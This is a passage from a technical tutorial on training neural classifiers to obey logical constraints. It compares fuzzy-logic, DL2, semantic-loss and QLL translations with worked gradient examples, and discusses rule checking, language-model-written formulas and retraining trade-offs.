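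A probe's errors also matter more when the antecedent is rare. Suppose a probe for the whole combination correctly classifies 81% of the photographs with it and 81% of those without it. It would flag about 32 of the 40 photographs with the combination, along with about 372 of the other 1,960, so more than nine in ten of the flagged photographs would be false alarms. The expert should therefore look through a sample of the flagged photographs before training on them.

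The last check is to count the training labels that contradict the rule. These labels pull the network away from the constraint and limit the accuracy of any network that obeys it. They may be mistakes or exceptions that the expert forgot, and only inspecting the examples will show which.

For the driving dataset ROAD-R, Giunchiglia and colleagues kept only the rules that every label satisfied, so they dropped the rule that nothing can move towards the car and away from it at the same time. They attributed the contradictions to errors in the labels, but removing the rule kept the dataset compatible with earlier work. Khan, Teeti and colleagues (2024) included the same rule among the 251 they wrote for *ROAD-Waymo* before annotation began. A program sent every violation back to the annotators, who needed four rounds to remove them all. They corrected 6,276 annotations of tubes, the sequences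 of boxes that follow one road user through a video, in a dataset with about 54,000 tubes. Correcting the labels is clearly better when the rule is true by definition, as this one is, because deleting the rule leaves the network to learn from labels known to be wrong.

### Rules of thumb and requirements

Experts often state as a rule something that is only usually true, such as "pedestrians cross at crossings". Giunchiglia and colleagues left this rule out of ROAD-R because people do not always follow it. The rule could be dangerous as a constraint on a classifier. In March 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed a woman who was pushing her bicycle across a road away from any crossing. Training a network to obey the rule would penalise it for recognising someone in her position as a pedestrian crossing the road.

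A rule needs an exception or a weaker form if the expert can think of a case in which the rule is false and the label is still right. *Neural-Symbolic Integration with Evolvable Policies* (2026) handles exceptions with an ordered list in which later rules override earlier ones. The expert could write "a photograph with a building does not show a desert road" and add below it "a photograph with a building and sand shows a desert road". Adding the second rule is stronger than putting ¬sand(x) into the antecedent of the first, which would only stop the first rule from applying to photographs with sand. The second rule requires the label "desert road" for any photograph with a building and sand, which would be wrong for a street beside a beach.

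Rules without exceptions can still conflict with other aims. Giunchiglia and colleagues expect requirements to contradict one another at times, and developers to add, adjust and cancel some of them during development. Somebody then has to decide which rule takes priority. A zoologist can settle whether foals have brown stripes, but whether two applicants with the same finances must get the same score is a matter for the lender, its regulator and the law. So is the distance used in an equal-treatment rule, because it determines which people count as similar. An engineer may choose a convenient distance without noticing this, so the choice should be recorded with the name of the person responsible.

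### Revising the rules

In theory revision, a field older than deep learning, a program changes a rule to fit the data instead of retraining a network to fit the rule. In the classical form, the user divides the knowledge into a part that must not change and a part that the program may revise. The program then looks for small changes to the second part that make it agree better with the examples.

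Bocklandt, Derkinderen and colleagues (2026), in *Propositional Theory Revision through Neural Concept Invention*, apply the idea to classifiers that combine a logical formula with neural networks. In their example, the task is to find photographs of birds or fish by Alice or Bob, with the extra condition that Alice's animals cannot fly. The only annotations are the photographer, the type of bones and whether the animal has gills. An expert who knows that birds have hollow bones and fish have gills proposes

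(Alice ∨ Bob) ∧ (hollow bones ∨ gills)

This formula misses penguins, whose bones are not hollow, and it ignores the condition on Alice. The program, NeTheR, improves the formula one step at a time:

1. It inserts a new condition at some point in the formula. The condition can use an existing annotation, or it can be a neural concept, a small network that has no meaning yet.
2. It trains any neural concepts as part of the whole formula, using only the labels of the photographs.
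3. It looks for the next change with a score that favours large expected gains and penalises uncertain ones.
4. It stops when it reaches the maximum number of changes or expects no further improvement.

In the example, "Alice" becomes "Alice and no hollow bones", which excludes many of her flying animals. With enough data, the neural concept can learn to detect wings, which would let the formula classify penguins as birds. A limit on the number of changes keeps the result close to the expert's formula. Bocklandt and colleagues report that NeTheR generally outperformed competing methods on varied revision tasks.

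This approach has an obvious danger for correcting a classifier, because NeTheR trusts the labels and revises the rule to fit them. If nearly all the training photographs with open sky show desert roads, a rule that relies on the sky will fit the data well, and revision may weaken the condition that the expert added to prevent that reliance. A neural concept could even learn to detect the sky, and nobody could tell from the formula, because the concept's meaning comes from training. The older division of knowledge offers some protection, because the expert can put the objection in the part that must not change and allow revision only of details such as exceptions. The data for revision should also include streets under open skies, where the shortcut conflicts with the labels.

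### Constraints written by language models

Many experts who can describe a fault cannot write logic. Bortolotti and colleagues tested whether large language models could translate such descriptions into logic. They gave 11 models, with 8 to 117 billion parameters, a description of the rules for each of 18 tasks. These included digit addition, small sudokus, chest X-rays and the ROAD-R rules. Each model also received a complete list of the variables and their meanings, so it did not have to choose the predicates. The models wrote their formulas in five formats, including Python code, and a program returned any syntax errors to them for correction.

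Bortolotti and colleagues compared each formula with a correct one by counting the assignments (combinations of true and false values) that each allows. They call a formula strict if it excludes some valid assignments and allows no invalid ones. A permissive formula allows every valid assignment and some invalid ones, and an incomparable formula makes both kinds of error. They also computed the ratio of the number of assignments the formula allows to the number the correct formula allows.

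In one illustration, the correct rule is that if the light is green and the road is clear, the car moves forward. Its three true/false variables have eight possible assignments, and the rule excludes only one of them.

| Formula from the model | Assignments admitted | Relation to the correct rule | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| green ∧ clear → forward | 7 | Equal | 1.00 |
| green ∧ clear ↔ forward | 4 | Strict | 0.57 |
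| No restriction | 8 | Permissive | 1.14 |
| clear ∧ forward → green | 7 | Incomparable | 1.00 |

The bottom row shows why the ratio is not enough. The formula admits the right number of assignments but the wrong ones.

The study scores each formula by F1, which combines the share of admitted assignments that are valid with the share of valid assignments that are admitted. Average F1 varied widely between models, from 0.04 for the worst to 0.79 for the best, gpt-oss-120b. Across all models, F1 rose from 0.33 with brief task descriptions to 0.46 with detailed ones. For digit addition, the brief description gives only the sum rule, while the detailed one adds that each digit has exactly one value. People assume such background rules without being told, but a formula that omits them admits impossible answers.

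Bortolotti and colleagues then took three of the models, used the most successful instructions and format, and put the resulting formulas into classifiers as hard constraints. The models produced a usable formula in 41 of 54 attempts, and 37 of those were equivalent to the correct one. This is a good result, although many of the tasks are standard exercises with tidy rules. On ROAD-R, where people had written the rules for real traffic, gpt-oss-120b produced a formula that differed from the correct one, and the other two models failed.

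The worst of the usable formulas came from the smallest of the three models, qwen3-8b. The task used pairs of pictures, each showing two coloured shapes. A pair is valid if the two shapes match in both pictures or differ in both, or if the two colours match in both or differ in both. The model's formula admitted only 2% of the valid assignments. Because the constraint was hard, the classifier could never predict the other 98%, however clear the pictures were.

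The classifier's F1 on the task fell from 0.81 to 0.70. Equivalent formulas from the other two models also lowered it, by 0.04 and 0.05, so the faulty formula probably accounts for only part of the drop. More worryingly, every prediction still satisfied the correct rule, because a formula that is too strict permits only valid answers. A test for rule violations therefore cannot detect the error. Formulas that were too permissive did less damage. In a path-finding task, two of them allowed 75% too many assignments, but F1 fell by at most 0.03. A network can learn from the training data to avoid invalid answers that the formula allows, but it cannot learn to give valid answers that a hard constraint excludes.

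Automatic checks catch only some of these errors. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026), which translates text into a logic of events over time, rewards a language model for formulas that are satisfiable and non-trivial. The 2% formula would pass both tests. *Improving Symbolic Translation of Language Models for Logical Reasoning* (2026) notes that a wrong quantifier, operator or predicate can produce a well-formed formula with the wrong meaning, which standard parsers and theorem provers do not detect. The expert can detect it without reading any logic if a program describes, in plain language, some assignments that the formula admits and some that it excludes. For example, if the formula admits a red-headed woodpecker with a green head, anyone who knows birds would see that it is wrong.

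## Turning the constraint into a training loss

Once the formula is right, the next step is to turn it into a logical loss. There are several ways to compute this loss, and they can give different results for how badly a classifier breaks a rule and which of its outputs should change.

The rule ∀x: shark(x) → fish(x) is a simple enough example to work through by hand with each method. Suppose a network that scores each class separately gives a photograph a shark score a = 0.9 and a fish score b = 0.2.

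### Why a true-or-false test is not enough

With a threshold of 0.5, the network labels the photograph "shark" but not "fish", so the rule is false. If training raised the fish score to 0.3, the rule would still be false. It becomes true only when the fish score rises above 0.5 or the shark score falls below 0.5.

Training relies on gradients. The gradient of a loss with respect to a weight is the change in the loss per unit of change in the weight, for a very small change. Suppose a loss equals 1 while the rule is false and 0 once it is true. While the rule is false, a very small change in any weight leaves the loss at 1, so every gradient is zero and the training algorithm cannot determine which weights to change or in which direction.

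A usable loss must already be lower at a fish score of 0.21 than at 0.20. We can compare such losses by their gradients with respect to a and b alone, because the training algorithm multiplies these by the gradients of the two scores with respect to each weight, and the score gradients do not depend on the formula.

### Fuzzy logic

For the framework behind the quagga experiment, Badreddine, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues (2020), in *Logic Tensor Networks*, define the connectives as follows:

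| Formula | Degree of truth |
|---|---|
| ¬A | 1 − a |
| A ∧ B | ab |
| A ∨ B | a + b − ab |
| A → B | 1 − a + ab |

The formulas for "or" and "if-then" follow from those for "not" and "and". "A or B" is false only if both parts are false, so its formula is 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b), which equals a + b − ab. "If A then B" means the same as "not A, or B". Replacing a with 1 − a in the formula for "or" gives (1 − a) + b − (1 − a)b, which simplifies to 1 − a + ab.

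For the photograph, the rule's degree of truth is 1 − 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28. Its gradient is b − 1 = −0.8 for the shark score and a = 0.9 for the fish score. Raising the fish score by 0.01 therefore increases the degree of truth by 0.009, and lowering the shark score by 0.01 increases it by 0.008. Training on the rule pushes the shark score down almost as strongly as it pushes the fish score up, even if the animal is a shark. Only the ordinary loss, which uses the photograph's label, pushes the scores towards the correct answer.

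The sigmoid function that produces the scores alters this balance. Its gradient is s(1 − s), which shrinks as the score s approaches 0 or 1. This is 0.09 for the shark score and 0.16 for the fish score. At the sigmoid's input, the gradients are −0.072 for the shark and 0.144 for the fish, so the push on the fish score is twice as strong.

Other fuzzy logics define the implication differently, with different results for the same photograph:

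| Implication | Degree of truth if a > b | Result | Gradient for a | Gradient for b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reichenbach | 1 − a + ab | 0.28 | −0.80 | 0.90 |
| Łukasiewicz | 1 − a + b | 0.30 | −1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gödel | b | 0.20 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Product logic | b/a | 0.22 | −0.25 | 1.11 |

*Logic Tensor Networks* uses the Reichenbach implication. The name "product logic" causes confusion because some authors use it for all the definitions in the first table, while logicians use it for a system whose implication is b/a.

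Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues (2026) point out in *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification* that if a is no greater than b, the last three implications are completely true and their gradients are zero. This suits the rule that sharks are fish, because if the fish score is at least as high as the shark score, no shared threshold can produce "shark" without "fish", so there is nothing to correct. It suits the quagga rule less well, because that rule's antecedent comes from probes and its consequent from the network's output. A probe reading of 0.6 and an output of 0.6 need not mean the same thing, so comparing them is a poor test of whether the rule holds.

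Van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen analysed a large collection of these operators. According to Badreddine and colleagues' summary, many operators have gradients that vanish or explode, and some pass a gradient to only one of their inputs. Among the matched sets of operators, the product "and" with its corresponding "or" and the Reichenbach implication generally performed best. Van Krieken and colleagues also introduced sigmoidal implications, which did better than the others in several tasks where only some examples had labels.

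### From one photograph to "for all"

Each photograph now has a degree of truth, and the "for all" in the rule has to combine them into a satisfaction level. Badreddine and colleagues use

satisfaction level = 1 − ( mean of (1 − truth)^p )^(1/p)

where p is a number of at least 1 that the user chooses. The logical loss can then be 1 minus this level. With p = 1, the formula is the ordinary average. With p = 2, it is 1 minus the root-mean-square error. As p grows, the level approaches the lowest degree of truth in the set, which is closest to the logician's "for all", since a single counterexample makes a universal statement false.

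Suppose the rule's degree of truth is 0.28 on one photograph and 0.95 on nine others. The gradient for each photograph is proportional to (1 − truth)^(p − 1), so p determines how much the first photograph influences training relative to the others.

| p | Satisfaction level | Gradient for the bad photograph, relative to each of the others |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | equal |
| 2 | 0.77 | 14 times as large |
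| 6 | 0.51 | about 620,000 times as large |

A high p concentrates training on the worst violations. This is useful if those violations are real, but the worst one may come from a mislabeled photograph, or from one in which a probe has misclassified a fence as stripes. With p = 6, such a photograph would almost entirely determine the direction of training. A low value such as p = 2 is a safer starting value when the antecedent depends on a probe.

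The average also hides violations of rules whose antecedent is rarely true. In the earlier example, 40 of 2,000 photographs showed a building, open sky and no sand. If the network broke the rule completely on all 40 and satisfied it on the rest, the level with p = 1 would still be 0.98.

Badreddine and colleagues offer a guarded "for all" as an alternative. It selects the inputs that meet a condition, then averages the consequent over only those inputs. In this example, the level would be 0. The selection is yes or no, so the condition receives no gradient, and training cannot raise the level by making the condition false. This works well if the condition comes from labels or metadata. If it comes from a probe, the user has to set a threshold, and the guard excludes every photograph that scores just below it. When no photograph in a batch meets the condition, the level is 1 by definition.

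Gradients can fail when truth values are exactly 0 or 1. If two statements both have a truth of 0, the product "and" has a zero gradient for both, even though both are completely false. With p = 2, the level contains a square root, and software that computes gradients step by step may divide by zero if every photograph satisfies the rule completely. Badreddine and colleagues avoid these problems by adjusting the inputs slightly. For example, they replace a with (1 − ε)a + ε, where ε is a very small number, so that no input to the product "and" is exactly 0. They found this important for stable training.

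### DL2

DL2, which Fischer and colleagues introduced in 2019, starts from comparisons between numbers instead of degrees of truth. Each formula has a cost, and a cost of 0 means that it is satisfied. Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues (2026), in *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory*, restate the definitions:

| Formula | Cost |
|---|---|
| r ≤ s | r − s if this is positive, otherwise 0 |
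| r ≠ s | a small constant if r and s are equal, otherwise 0 |
| A ∧ B | cost of A + cost of B |
| A ∨ B | cost of A × cost of B |

A sum of losses is 0 only if every loss is 0, while a product is 0 if any of them is. The table has no entry for "not" or "if". DL2 negates a comparison by reversing it, so "not r ≤ s" becomes "s < r", which it writes as "s ≤ r and s ≠ r". The user has to rewrite "if A then B" as "not A, or B".

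The shark rule can be written as "the shark score is at most 0.5, or the fish score is at least 0.5". The shark score is 0.4 too high and the fish score is 0.3 too low, so the loss is 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12. Its gradient is 0.3 with respect to the shark score and −0.4 with respect to the fish score. Training minimizes the loss, so it lowers the shark score and raises the fish score, as it did under fuzzy logic.

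The loss depends heavily on the targets in the comparisons. If the user asks for "a shark score of 0, or a fish score of 1", the loss is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, which equals the fuzzy logic loss of 1 − 0.28 and has the same gradients. With targets of 0.5, the loss reaches zero as soon as the thresholded prediction satisfies the rule. Training may therefore leave the fish score at 0.51, and a slightly different photograph could score below 0.5. A target of 0.7 would leave some margin. The user could also compare the scores directly and require a ≤ b, which gives a loss of 0.7 here and matches the Łukasiewicz implication.

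Multiplication makes "or" the weaker part of the system. In *Learning with Logical Constraints but without Shortcut Satisfaction*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) object that it distorts the size of the loss and creates points where training can stall. They give the example of requiring a number v to equal 1, 2 or 3. The product of the three distances peaks between each pair of neighboring solutions, at about 1.42 and 2.58 (Li and colleagues give 1.5 and 2.5), where its gradient is zero. This fault is mild because training moves away from a peak, though slowly at first, unless it starts exactly there.

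Using the smaller cost for "or" instead of the product can stop training before it reaches a solution. Li and colleagues consider "v² ≤ −1 or 3v ≥ 2", whose first part is impossible. At v = 0, the costs are 1 and 2, so the minimum is the cost of the impossible part. Its gradient is zero there, so training stops. DL2's product has a gradient of −3 at the same point, and gradient descent leads to the solution at v = 2/3.

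### Semantic loss

Xu and colleagues proposed the semantic loss in 2018. It treats each score as the probability that a statement is true and computes the probability that the whole formula is true, assuming the statements are independent. The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability.

With two statements, there are four possible assignments of true and false:

| Shark | Fish | Probability | Rule |
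|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 | Satisfied |
| True | False | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 | Broken |
| False | True | 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 | Satisfied |
| False | False | 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 | Satisfied |

The probabilities of the three satisfying assignments add up to 0.28, the same value as in fuzzy logic. The two match because ab is the probability that A and B both happen if they are independent, so 1 − a + ab is the probability that A does not happen without B. The semantic loss is −log 0.28, or about 1.27.

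The logarithm divides the gradients by 0.28, so they become about 2.9 for the shark score and −3.2 for the fish score. This division changes the gradients little when a formula is nearly satisfied and a lot when it is nearly certain to be false. For example, if three statements joined by "and" all have scores of 0.1, the fuzzy truth has a gradient of only 0.01 for each score, while the semantic loss has a gradient of size 10. The logarithm also puts the loss on the same scale as the ordinary loss. For the formula "this photograph shows a shark", the semantic loss is −log a, which is the usual loss for a photograph labelled "shark".

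DeepProbLog, which Giunchiglia and colleagues call probably one of the most famous systems in the field, uses the same kind of probability. The network outputs the probabilities of basic facts in a logic program, and the gradient passes from the program's answer back into the network.

The independence assumption is a simplification. If the shark and fish scores are both 0.9, the rule that sharks are fish gets a probability of 0.91 under this assumption, even though a network that always obeyed the rule could give the same scores. When the classes share a softmax, the assumption is wrong because exactly one class is true. The program should then add the scores of the permitted classes. For example, if the scores are 0.5 for "zebra" and 0.3 for "horse", "zebra or horse" has a probability of 0.8.

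### Formulas that repeat a variable

Fuzzy logic and probability no longer agree when a statement appears more than once in a formula. Suppose that every photograph in a collection shows a boat or a fish. The combined requirement is

(shark → fish) ∧ (boat ∨ fish)

and the boat score is 0.5. Under fuzzy logic, the two parts have degrees of truth of 0.28 and 0.6, and their product is 0.168. The correct probability is 0.24. If there is a fish, both parts are true, which contributes 0.2. If there is no fish, the photograph must show a boat and no shark, which contributes 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.04. Fuzzy logic gives a lower value because it treats the two parts as unrelated, so it counts the low fish score against both.

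Fuzzy logic can also give the same requirement different truth values depending on how it is worded. Flinkow and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise which faces of a die are visible, with the rule that exactly one of each pair of opposite faces can be seen. If two opposite faces have scores of 0.9 and 0.2, "at least one, and not both" has a fuzzy truth value of 0.754, while the equivalent "the first without the second, or the second without the first" has a value of 0.726. The probability is 0.74 for both wordings.

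These differences are small, but they grow as rules share more labels. If each statement appears only once, fuzzy logic with the definitions in the first table gives the exact probability, so a slower method is unnecessary.

### Properties that matter in training

A constraint loss should reach its target exactly when the classifier satisfies the formula. Otherwise, training may stop too early or keep changing a network that already obeys. DL2 has this property for any comparisons the user writes. The Reichenbach implication and the semantic loss reach zero only if a is 0 or b is 1, which a sigmoid never quite produces, so they continue to adjust the network on photographs whose labels already obey the rule. The adjustment is small when the scores are extreme, but when the shark and fish scores are both 0.6, the degree of truth is only 0.76.

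A stronger formula should also have at least as high a loss as a weaker one. Li and colleagues stress this because training rarely satisfies a formula completely, so the intermediate values must be meaningful. In the sea photograph example, "there is a fish" is stronger than the combined requirement, since any photograph with a fish satisfies both parts of that requirement. Yet fuzzy logic gives the stronger statement a truth of 0.2 and the weaker one 0.168. DL2, with targets of 0 and 1, gives a loss of 0.8 for the stronger and 1.12 for the weaker. Only the semantic loss ranks them correctly, because an event cannot be more probable than another that always accompanies it.

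Every part of a formula should also receive a gradient. If "and" takes the minimum of 0.2 and 0.9, raising the 0.9 to 0.95 doesn't change the result, so training works on one condition at a time. Varnai and Dimarogonas called an "and" "shadow-lifting" if improving any part improves the whole. They proved that no shadow-lifting "and" can both give "A and A" the same value as "A" and give the same result however the parts are grouped. The product and DL2's sum have shadow-lifting, which the minimum lacks, but they count a repeated rule twice.

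Affeldt and colleagues checked such properties for seven logics with Rocq, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. They conclude that the product logic with implication b/a and DL2 are the most promising for combining shadow-lifting, standard algebraic laws and a sound proof system. They also found errors in earlier proofs, including their own. When they added comparisons to the fuzzy logics, they had wrongly assumed that the results always lay between 0 and 1. An engineer who writes a translation can make similar mistakes. An easy safeguard is to evaluate the translated formula on every combination of 0s and 1s (eight for a formula with three predicates) and compare the results with the truth table.

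### Keeping a gradient after the rule is satisfied

Zero gradients are harmless if the rule covers a fixed list of photographs and the network already obeys it on all of them. They cause trouble for stability rules, which cover every image that differs from a photograph by at most ε in each pixel. No program can average over all these images. Instead, Flinkow and colleagues search for the worst one:

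1. The search starts at or near a training photograph.
2. It changes the pixels in the direction that raises the logical loss, without letting any of them move by more than ε.
3. After several such steps, training adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the resulting image.

If the network satisfies the rule on the original photograph and on very similar images, the DL2 loss is zero all around the starting point. Its gradient there is also zero, so the search has no direction to follow, even if a violation lies a little further away.

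Flinkow and colleagues designed Quantitative Linear Logic (QLL) to avoid this. Its values run from minus infinity (completely true) to plus infinity (completely false), and a formula counts as satisfied if its value is 0 or less. Negation changes the sign, and "if A then B" is the value of B minus the value of A. The other two connectives are

A ∧ B = (1/p) log(e^(pa) + e^(pb))

A ∨ B = −(1/p) log(e^(−pa) + e^(−pb))

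Here a and b are QLL values, and p controls how closely the connectives approximate the maximum and the minimum. This p is unrelated to the one in the satisfaction level. If A has a value of 3 and B a value of 1, then with p = 1 the value of "A and B" is 3.13, and the gradients are 0.88 for A and 0.12 for B. The condition further from being satisfied gets most of the gradient, but the other still gets some. Writing "A and A" instead of "A" adds only (log 2)/p to the value.

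To apply QLL to the shark photograph, one can use the sigmoid's inputs with their signs reversed. The shark score of 0.9 becomes −2.20 and the fish score of 0.2 becomes 1.39, so the implication has a value of 3.58. This value falls to 0 when the two scores are equal and keeps falling if the fish score rises further. The search therefore has a slope to follow, but training can also keep lowering the loss by changing the scores after the rule is satisfied. This is a drawback for a narrow correction, and cutting the loss off at zero would bring back the flat region.

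Networks trained with QLL passed formal verification more often than those trained with the other logics, but Flinkow and colleagues could not separate the effect of the unlimited range of values from that of the connectives. They also have not proved how low the loss must be to guarantee that the rule holds.

### The cost of computing the probability

Fuzzy logic and DL2 go through a formula once, so their computing time grows roughly in proportion to the formula's length. The semantic loss requires the total probability of all satisfying assignments, and each new variable doubles the number of possible assignments. In the driving dataset ROAD-R, about 5 million assignments satisfy the rules, and adding up that many products for every example would be too slow.

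This calculation is weighted model counting, and no known method does it quickly for every formula. Even deciding whether a formula has a satisfying assignment is hard in general, and counting all such assignments is at least as hard.

Many formulas have a structure that makes counting easier, however. The probability of 0.24 for the sea photographs did not require all eight assignments, because splitting the problem into "fish" and "no fish" led to

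fish + (1 − fish) × (1 − shark) × boat

where each word stands for its score. A knowledge compiler looks for such splits automatically and turns the formula into an arithmetic circuit, a network of additions and multiplications. AIhub's *Learning from logical constraints with lower- and upper-bound arithmetic circuits* (2026) uses a formula of this shape as its example. A program evaluates the circuit from the bottom up to get the probability and differentiates it from the top down to get the gradients. Compilation can be slow, but it happens only once, and training can then use the circuit for every example. If the compiler finds no good splits, the circuit itself may be too large to build.

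One workaround is to stop the compiler early. The partial circuit contains only some of the satisfying assignments, so it gives a lower bound on the probability. Dierckx, Dubray and Nijssen, whose research the AIhub article summarises, showed that a partial circuit's gradients can be badly wrong even when its probability is nearly right.

The shark rule shows how this can happen. Suppose the compiler has found only the assignment "shark and fish". The lower bound is ab = 0.18, and its gradient for the shark score is +0.2. The correct gradient is −0.8, so the partial circuit pushes this score in the wrong direction.

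The LUBAC method adds a second circuit for the violating assignments the compiler has found. Subtracting their probability from 1 gives an upper bound on the probability that the constraint is satisfied. In the example, "shark without fish" is the only violating assignment, so the upper bound is 1 − 0.72 = 0.28, which is exact and has the correct gradient. In larger problems, neither bound is usually exact. LUBAC estimates the gradient from both circuits, which limits the possible error. The distance between the bounds indicates whether further compilation is worthwhile. According to AIhub, the second circuit adds almost no running time.

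The estimated gradient can still differ in direction from the true one, and the bounds can be loose. Dierckx and colleagues tested LUBAC by learning the parameters of Bayesian networks, which model how probabilities depend on one another, not by training image classifiers. In those tests, a single bound sometimes generalised better, but its results varied much more.

### Choosing a translation

The choice depends mainly on whether the rule concerns classes or numerical scores, and on whether it repeats any of its variables.

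| Constraint | Suitable translation |
|---|---|
| Mutual exclusion or class hierarchy, one rule at a time | Minus the logarithm of the fuzzy truth, which equals the semantic loss |
| "Exactly one", or many rules that share labels | Semantic loss with a compiled circuit |
| Rule whose condition comes from labels or metadata | Guarded "for all" |
| Monotonicity or equal treatment | DL2 comparisons |
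| Stability under small changes | Comparisons with a search for the worst image, preferably in QLL |
| Ban on a concept | Distance between the two scores |

The street correction belongs in the first row if its conditions come from probes. The formula building(x) ∧ sky(x) ∧ ¬sand(x) → ¬desert(x) uses each predicate once, so its degree of truth is simply

1 − building × sky × (1 − sand) × desert

With scores of 0.8, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.7, this is 0.55, and the gradient for the desert-road score is −0.65. Calculating this doesn't require a circuit, and neither does calculating the probability of each mutual exclusion in ROAD-R, which is 1 − ab. Only the probability that all 243 rules hold together requires a circuit. If compiling the rules into one takes too long, adding their separate losses is a reasonable substitute, although it counts overlapping rules more than once.

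Comparisons fit poorly into fuzzy logic. To keep the truth of r ≤ s between 0 and 1, Affeldt and colleagues divide the difference between r and s by their sum. Predicting that a patient has a 1% risk of diabetes within five years but 0.5% within ten would therefore give the same loss as predicting 60% and 30%. DL2's loss would be 0.005 for the first pair and 0.3 for the second, which is closer to what a doctor would care about. For an equal-treatment constraint, DL2's loss is the amount by which the gap between two scores exceeds the permitted ε. If a man and a woman with the same finances have scores of 0.62 and 0.55 and ε is 0.02, the loss is 0.05.

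The expert bans a concept by writing an equivalence, desert(x) ↔ desert(x*), between a photograph and a copy with a different sky, so the ban looks like a rule about classes. Suppose both images have a desert-road score of 0.7. The sky has made no difference, yet the equivalence has a fuzzy truth of only 0.62 and a probability of 0.58. Both numbers would rise if the two scores moved closer to 1, so training to increase either one would make the network more confident instead of less dependent on the sky. The absolute difference between the scores is zero here and becomes positive only when changing the sky changes the score.

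## Retraining the network and balancing accuracy against the constraint

Retraining minimises the ordinary loss plus λ times the logical loss. Besides λ, the engineer has to choose the starting weights, the layers that may change, the data and the stopping point. These choices largely determine how much of the network's other behaviour stays the same.

### The retraining procedure

The classifier that mistakes streets for desert roads has 2,000 training photographs, and 40 of them show a building, open sky and no sand. A reasonable way to retrain it has six steps.

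1. Start from the saved weights. Training from scratch makes sense if many of the labels have changed, or if the fault lies in features that the whole network depends on. For a narrow correction it is a poor choice, because two networks trained from different random weights disagree on some photographs even without a new rule.
2. Choose which layers may change. To find out whether the last layer is enough, train a linear classifier on the activations that enter it, with streets under open sky as one class and desert roads as the other. If it works on new photographs, the last layer can learn the same distinction. If it fails, earlier layers have to change too. A concept probe may then misread the new activations, so it should take its readings from a frozen copy of the original network.
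3. Mix the data. Many random batches would contain none of the 40 photographs. Batches of 24 ordinary labelled photographs and 8 of the 40 give the rule a gradient every time. However, one pass through the other 1,960 photographs then takes 82 batches and repeats each of the 40 about 16 times, so the network may memorise them. More photographs of the same kind reduce that risk, and they need no labels.
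4. Lower the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights. A tenth of the original rate is a common starting point.
5. Set λ, by one of the methods described below.
6. Fix the stopping rule in advance. The engineer chooses a highest acceptable conditional violation rate and a lowest acceptable accuracy. After every epoch (one pass through the training data), they save the weights and check both limits on validation data, which are labelled photographs kept out of training. The fresh sample that the expert set aside when confirming the fault is for the final test, so it should play no part in these checks.

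### Catastrophic forgetting

Retraining can destroy earlier abilities because many inputs depend on the same weights. Suppose the sigmoid that produces the zebra score receives

2 × stripe + 2 × equid + 0 × bw − 1

where each concept is 1 if present and 0 if absent. A zebra and a quagga both get 3, which is a score of 0.95.

If training uses only the quagga rule, the gradient lowers the weights for "stripe" and "equid" and the constant term, since all three contribute to the quagga's score. The weight for "bw" stays at 0 because the quagga lacks that concept. Lowering the other three numbers by 2 each reduces the quagga's sum to −3, which gives a score of 0.05. The zebra's sum also drops to −3, so the network no longer recognises zebras. The logical loss does not penalise this, because a black-and-white zebra satisfies the rule whatever its score.

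Labelled zebras change the outcome because the ordinary loss pushes all four numbers up when the zebras' score falls. This partly cancels the quagga rule's push on the three numbers that both animals share, while the weight for "bw" keeps rising. Once that weight reaches 6, the zebra's score is back at 3 and the quagga's is still −3.

A real network uses shared weights to classify lorries, teapots and zebras, so the labelled data should cover every class. If the original data is no longer available, the engineer can record the old network's scores on a large set of unlabelled photographs and penalise the new network for departing from them, except where the new rule applies. This preserves the old network's abilities, but also its other mistakes.

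### Searching for violations

The street rule needs only photographs of streets, but a stability rule needs the search from the previous section for the worst image in the region around each photograph. The usual search method is projected gradient descent, which moves any pixel that leaves the permitted range back to the edge. Training then minimises

ordinary loss + λ × (highest logical loss found in the region)

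Random noise is a poor substitute for this search. For example, a sigmoid's input might be a weighted sum of 784 pixels, with every weight equal to 0.1 or −0.1. If each pixel can move by up to 0.3, the sum can change by as much as 784 × 0.1 × 0.3, or about 23.5. Random changes within the same limit mostly cancel, and typically change the sum by about 0.5.

Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues (2025), in *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning*, found a gap of this kind on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Under their rule, no output may change by more than 0.05 when the pixels change by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Their search took 20 steps from each of 30 random starting points.

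| Training | Accuracy | Rule holds on random images | Rule holds on searched images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 99.3% | 85.6% | 0.5% |
| With DL2 | 97.0% | 98.1% | 92.4% |
| With fuzzy logic | 86.3% | 99.2% | 92.2% |

The search finds a violation near almost every digit for the network trained on labels alone, even though that network looks fairly stable under random noise. DL2 removed most of these violations but lowered accuracy by 2.3 points. Fuzzy logic lowered accuracy by 13 points and did no better on the searched images. All the figures are slightly too favorable, because Flinkow and colleagues chose the best of the last ten epochs by test results, and a search can always miss a violation.

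The same method works on tables of numbers if each input has its own fixed range. For example, a lender might require that no applicant with an income between £30,000 and £40,000 and no missed payments gets a risk score above 0.2. The search covers every combination within those ranges. It cannot handle a range that depends on another input, such as debts below half the income.

The search is of little use for the quagga rule. Small changes to the pixels of a zebra photograph produce a noisy image of a zebra, and when the antecedent comes from a probe, the search may only find images that fool the probe. Training the network to follow a rule about brown striped animals requires photographs of such animals.

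### A fixed constraint weight

The simplest way to set λ is to retrain the network with several fixed values and compare the results on validation data. A value that works well for one logic may not suit another, because their losses have different scales. For the shark photograph in the previous section, the losses ranged from 0.12 to 1.27. Papers also define λ differently. In *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning*, λ multiplies the ordinary loss and 1 − λ multiplies the logical loss, so a higher λ weakens the constraint.

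If training always found the lowest possible total, raising λ could never increase the logical loss. Let L₁ and C₁ be the ordinary and logical losses of the best network for a weight λ₁, and L₂ and C₂ those of the best network for a larger weight λ₂. Each network is the best for its own weight, so

L₁ + λ₁C₁ ≤ L₂ + λ₁C₂

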